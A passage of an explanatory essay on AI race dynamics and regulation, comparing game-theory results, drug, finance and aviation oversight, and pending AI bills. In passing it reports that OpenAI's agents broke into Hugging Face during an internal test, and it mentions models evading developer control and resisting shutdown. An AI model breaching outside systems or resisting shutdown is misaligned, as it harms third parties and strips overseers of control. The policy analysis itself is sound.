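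Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or the kind that never stops, and news takes two years to arrive on average. If the firms put the chance that a rival is rational below about 9 percent, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race. Above 17 percent, racing becomes less likely as trust grows, and at 50 percent the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

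Such low trust is enough only because the technology is so deadly. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms race to disaster unless each thinks there is at least a 38 percent chance that its rival is rational.

Faster news can also make things worse, because a firm can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. When trust is about 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes longer than 2.3 years. If news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather let the other stop first, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again when news takes less than about seven months. A regulator that slightly improves monitoring between rivals that deeply distrust each other could therefore end their cooperation.

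### When firms would pace themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms would slow down voluntarily.

Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and there is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of it. Progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever a firm is ahead of safety, then:

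- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race
- if λ is between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is

The first threshold is how much faster both firms' profits grow when both race. If the hazard is below it, racing is worth the risk to them. The second threshold is how much growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, a leading firm does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never will.

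Suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 32 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. The thresholds are then 4 and 20 percent a year. At a hazard of 3 percent a year, both firms race, although ten years of racing would carry a 26 percent chance of disaster. Voluntary pacing is least likely when the hazard is low, but because the firms count only their own lost profits, they can rationally race at a hazard that is far too high for society.

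Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a firm may be well ahead before its rival finds out. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a hazard of 5 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms can sustain pacing only if new models become known within a year. With a hazard of 10 percent, that delay can exceed five years.

It also matters when the firms start. If their models are already far ahead of safety, the leader would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, and would be in danger throughout, so it may prefer to keep racing. Faster safety research helps because it shortens that wait and lowers both thresholds.

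People don't always cooperate even when it pays. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), a laboratory experiment about a shared disaster rather than a technology race. Students played in groups of six, and each started with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, they could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account and then see what the others had put in. If the account didn't reach 120 euros by the end, there was a known probability that everyone in the group would lose whatever they had left. A student who paid a fair share of 20 euros kept the other 20 if the group succeeded.

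| Probability of losing everything if the group fails | Expected amount left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |

At the lowest risk, the students were right not to pay, just as firms race when the hazard is low. At the highest risk, half of the groups still failed, even though the students could see every move and each would have been five times better off if the group had cooperated. The students were playing for small sums, however, and none of them could win a market by not paying.

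### What a regulator can supply

A regulator can give rivals reliable information about each other and a common limit, both of which they lack. Inspections of internal models help a firm learn sooner that a rival is cheating, and make it easier to trust that a rival will stop. A common limit means that no firm has to stop first, whereas with verification alone each may wait for the others. If nobody verifies compliance, though, a limit gives an advantage to whoever breaks it secretly.

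The choice of what to limit depends partly on what the regulator can check. Computing power is fairly easy to detect, and training a model looks different from serving customers. Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from research on more capable models, so a company could appear to meet a minimum share for safety without actually doing so. The hazard is the hardest to measure, since assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

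A risk ceiling also depends on whose evidence the assessors use. If they rely on the company's private tests, a company that grows more confident will get permission to continue, and weak optimism becomes a problem again. The limits Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend avoid this because they change only with the regulator's own evidence. A regulator could use its own risk estimate to set a cap on computing power or users for each date, and then enforce the cap instead of the estimate.

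A domestic limit can slow every company in one country, but it does not bind a foreign rival, so it can slow them only by as much as that country's lead allows. In Gan's model of three labs, this constraint raises the risk of catastrophe from 6 percent to 47 percent. Most of what a common limit could achieve there therefore depends on an agreement with the rival or a much larger safety effort in the time available.

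## How do existing rules and AI proposals compare with the theory?

Regulators already use limits much like adaptive sandboxes and speed limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo count about 100 regulatory sandboxes worldwide by 2023, but say economists know surprisingly little about how they work. Whether a real rule resembles the theory depends on who the principal is, what the rule limits, what evidence changes the limit and who can stop the work. The table gives these details for three older institutions.

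| | Drug trials (US) | Financial sandbox (UK) | Aircraft certification (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | FDA | Financial Conduct Authority | Federal Aviation Administration |
| What it limits | People exposed, then sales | Length of the test and number of customers | Designs that may fly |
| What moves the limit | Results of each trial | Results of the test | Safety findings, many by the manufacturer's staff |
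| Who can stop | Company, FDA, ethics boards | Firm, regulator | Manufacturer, regulator |
| How it works | Hard limit | Hard limit for firms that join | Hard limit |

### Drug trials

Before a company in the United States gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a trial plan. The FDA has 30 days to object. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, about a third of those pass phase 2, and about 25 to 30 percent of the drugs that reach phase 3 pass it. The FDA can halt a trial at any time, and no company may sell the drug until the agency approves it.

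The limit on participant numbers doesn't help if a trial goes too fast. In 2006, a London research unit gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. All six were seriously ill within an hour and a half, and all needed intensive care. An official inquiry recommended that researchers testing such drugs treat one person first and wait before treating others, which is a speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's sense.

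Even a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of missing a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so evidence collection has to continue after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that 71 of the 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety problem that led to a serious new warning, an official safety notice or, in only three cases, withdrawal from the market.

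Researchers have estimated the harm from approving dangerous drugs and from delaying useful ones. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the faster reviews that drug companies have paid for since 1992. They estimated that getting drugs sooner gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. This suggests that reviews before 1992 were too slow, although drugs that are never withdrawn can also do harm.

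### Financial sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016. A firm with a new financial product applies to test it on a limited number of customers, usually for about six months, with safeguards such as a plan to compensate anyone who loses money. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the regulator accepted 50, and 41 ran tests.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Giulio Cornelli and co-authors, 2024) compares firms already in a sandbox with similar firms outside it, using the fact that firms entered in separate rounds. After entering, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The regulator chose the entrants, so some of this effect may reflect their quality. The study measures the benefit to firms but not whether customers were any safer.

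Investors may have treated admission as an endorsement. The law professor Hilary Allen has accused regulators of becoming sponsors of the firms they admitted, which would give them a reason to interpret test results favorably. In the worked example, a regulator that credited itself with an extra 20 whenever one of its firms launched safely would act as if the gain were 30 instead of 10. Its threshold would fall from 0.9 to 90/120, or 0.75, the same as the developer's.

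### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make safety findings on its behalf. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

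Late in the design, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

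FAA certification was formally a hard limit, since no airline could fly the plane without it. But the evidence for lifting that limit came largely from the company. The adaptive sandbox's guarantee has the same weakness.

The FAA was also slow to use its own evidence. After the first crash, it calculated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

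The inquiries explain only one failure, so they can't show how often delegation causes accidents. The FAA used similar arrangements for other airliners during a period when flying became much safer. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

A later FAA rule is much closer to the theory. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency capped production at 38 planes a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed Boeing's production lines.

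### The rules and proposals for AI

| Rule or proposal | Who sets the limit | What it limits | What moves the limit | Who can stop | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | National authorities | Tests before sale, for firms that join | Supervised tests | Authority | Hard limit inside, with protection from fines |
| Computing thresholds | Legislatures | Nothing directly | Amendments | Nobody | Trigger for disclosure and other duties |
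| Developers' frameworks | Developer | Models with dangerous abilities | Developer's tests | Developer | Voluntary limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Outside assessments and reports | Secretary of Commerce | Disclosure duty with penalties, and a temporary hard limit |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court | As above | Outside evaluations | Judge, if Commerce asks | Disclosure duty, and a hard limit by court order |
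| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Systems involved in serious incidents | Accidents | Homeland Security | Hard limit after an accident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Superintelligence and advanced development | For the pause, the creation of an agency | Federal government | Hard limit |

Nobody has measured whether any of these measures prevents accidents, so the comparison with drugs and aircraft is only an analogy. It is weakest for early tests, because a phase 1 drug trial mostly endangers its volunteers, while an early AI test can also affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

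**Sandboxes.** Every EU country must have an AI sandbox by August 2027, a deadline that became law on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the amended text (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), a developer and the national authority agree on a plan for testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority can suspend the tests if nothing else would deal with a significant risk. A developer that follows the plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

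Inside the sandbox, this is fairly close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule. But joining is voluntary, so the sandbox doesn't limit a developer that stays out. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also allows real-world tests of more kinds of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The protection from fines will matter most once the rules for high-risk systems apply. Lewis Silkin notes that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

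Allen's worry also applies here. Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. They must also give each developer an exit report, which other regulators have to take "positively into account".

**Computing thresholds.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. California's law and the main bill in Congress use a threshold of 10²⁶. None of these rules limits how large a model a developer may train.

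Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of the technology level if developers learn to get the same performance from less of it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the American thresholds.

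The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an official raise the US threshold but not lower it, even though the same clause requires the official to consider efficiency gains, which are a reason to lower it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for this.

Anthropic published the first developer safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will need before it releases or continues to develop a model with those abilities. These limits on development and release do change with evidence, but the developer gathers and interprets that evidence and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements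 if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

A framework like this is useful against carelessness, and it lets outsiders see when a developer changes its mind. It doesn't restrain a developer that honestly believes its model is safe enough at 0.8, because the limit moves with the developer's own belief.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the bills in the table by early December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump still opposes anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged "self-policing".

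The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make developers' frameworks legally binding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to publish a framework that meets minimum federal requirements and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. They could change the framework, but would have to publish a reason for any major change within 30 days.

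The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards. A model meets the standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is the same as society's condition for a launch in the worked example, a belief of at least 0.9.

Even if a model failed that test, the government could stop it only if the Secretary of Commerce first found an *imminent* catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Without new evidence, then, an emergency order lapses and the developer goes ahead, whereas the adaptive sandbox keeps the developer where it is.

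The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it, but deliberate defiance would also be a crime.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* makes a similar point. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report involve no harm, so the government would receive many warnings it couldn't act on.

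Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets a higher bar for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

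How much this matters depends on what the judge would want to see. Suppose the government had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous. In the worked example, it could then win only when the belief in safety was below 0.5. The developer doesn't want to launch below 0.75, so the court would never stop a launch that the developer wanted to make. To stop every launch that society expects to lose from, the judge would have to treat any chance of danger above one in ten as sufficient. The draft refers to risk, so a judge might do this, but the word "imminent" makes it less likely. (The FRONTIER Act has the same problem in a milder form, because the Secretary can act first and defend the order afterwards.)

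CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft AI safety bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were angrier and that the company promised to revise the draft.

The government has already stopped two models without either bill. Anthropic halted access to them on June 12, 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft would forbid any other department from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary's order the only federal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Both bills would give the government a clearer power to stop models but remove some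 less orderly ones.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, which has some value whatever the evidence shows because it preserves the option of stopping. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after certain incidents, so the limit would change only after accidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced and involved an unreleased model in such a test.

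The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these that would set a limit before anything goes wrong. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill as banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would end once the agency existed, regardless of the evidence about the technology, although the agency could presumably set adaptive limits afterwards. The bill also defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down, so a developer might learn that its system met the definition only after building it.

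### Weak rules in the wrong place

Most AI products involve at least two firms, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a specific use, such as hospitals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of them a regulator should hold to a minimum safety standard. They find that a weak standard for only the firm that adapts the model can make the product less safe than no standard at all.

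A simplified version without the product's performance shows why. Suppose customers pay 2 for each point of safety and the two firms split this equally. The developer moves first, and either firm can add s points at a cost of s²/20.

| Rule | Points the developer adds | Points the downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
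| Final product must reach 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Developer must reach 20, final product 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A minimum safety level of 16 lowers the product's safety to 16, from the 20 it reaches without the rule. The developer knows that the downstream firm has to reach 16 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety itself. The downstream firm does only the minimum, because further points would cost it more than they earn.

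Safety standards for both firms can make both better off. Each firm otherwise ignores the revenue that its own safety work earns for the other. The developer can also invest more when it knows that the downstream firm has to do its share. Laufer and colleagues prove similar results for a broad class of cost functions, and find that a rule aimed only at the developer doesn't backfire.

These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the effect in a real market, but they bear on what Congress leaves to the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would suspend for three years state laws on how developers build models, but keep state rules on how people use them. If the federal duties on developers were weak, this would come close to the arrangement that backfires in the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech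 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

### Would early limits prevent useful experiments?

The best evidence that strict rules would discourage exploration comes from medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34 percent (roughly seven months) longer in FDA review than later devices of that kind. Small firms were also less likely to go first. Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* studied device types for which the FDA had relaxed its rules. Firms then produced more and better new devices, especially small firms, and serious injuries and deaths didn't measurably increase. For some types they fell, perhaps because firms feared lawsuits more when they could no longer cite FDA approval in their defense.

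If the same is true of AI, a limit set before anyone understands the technology would mostly delay good products and protect existing firms. It would also prevent some of the experiments that could show the limit was too strict.

One reply is that the FDA chose to deregulate devices it knew well. Lawsuits can replace approval when a defective device injures a few patients at a time, but not when the harm is larger than the firm can pay for. Stern also found that reviews became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, while the novelty of the technology made little difference. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from regulators not having decided what they want, which they can fix without dropping the limit.

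The other reply is that a limit can still allow experiments. The adaptive sandbox allows any pilot that is worth its risk to society, as the phases of a drug trial do, and charges nothing for it. The FRONTIER Act exempts small developers and imposes its heavier duties only once a company has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

This reply assumes that someone can interpret the results and adjust the limit. The FDA has thousands of staff reviewing drugs, whereas the FRONTIER Act would create one new under secretary and rely on assessments by outside organisations that the developers hire.
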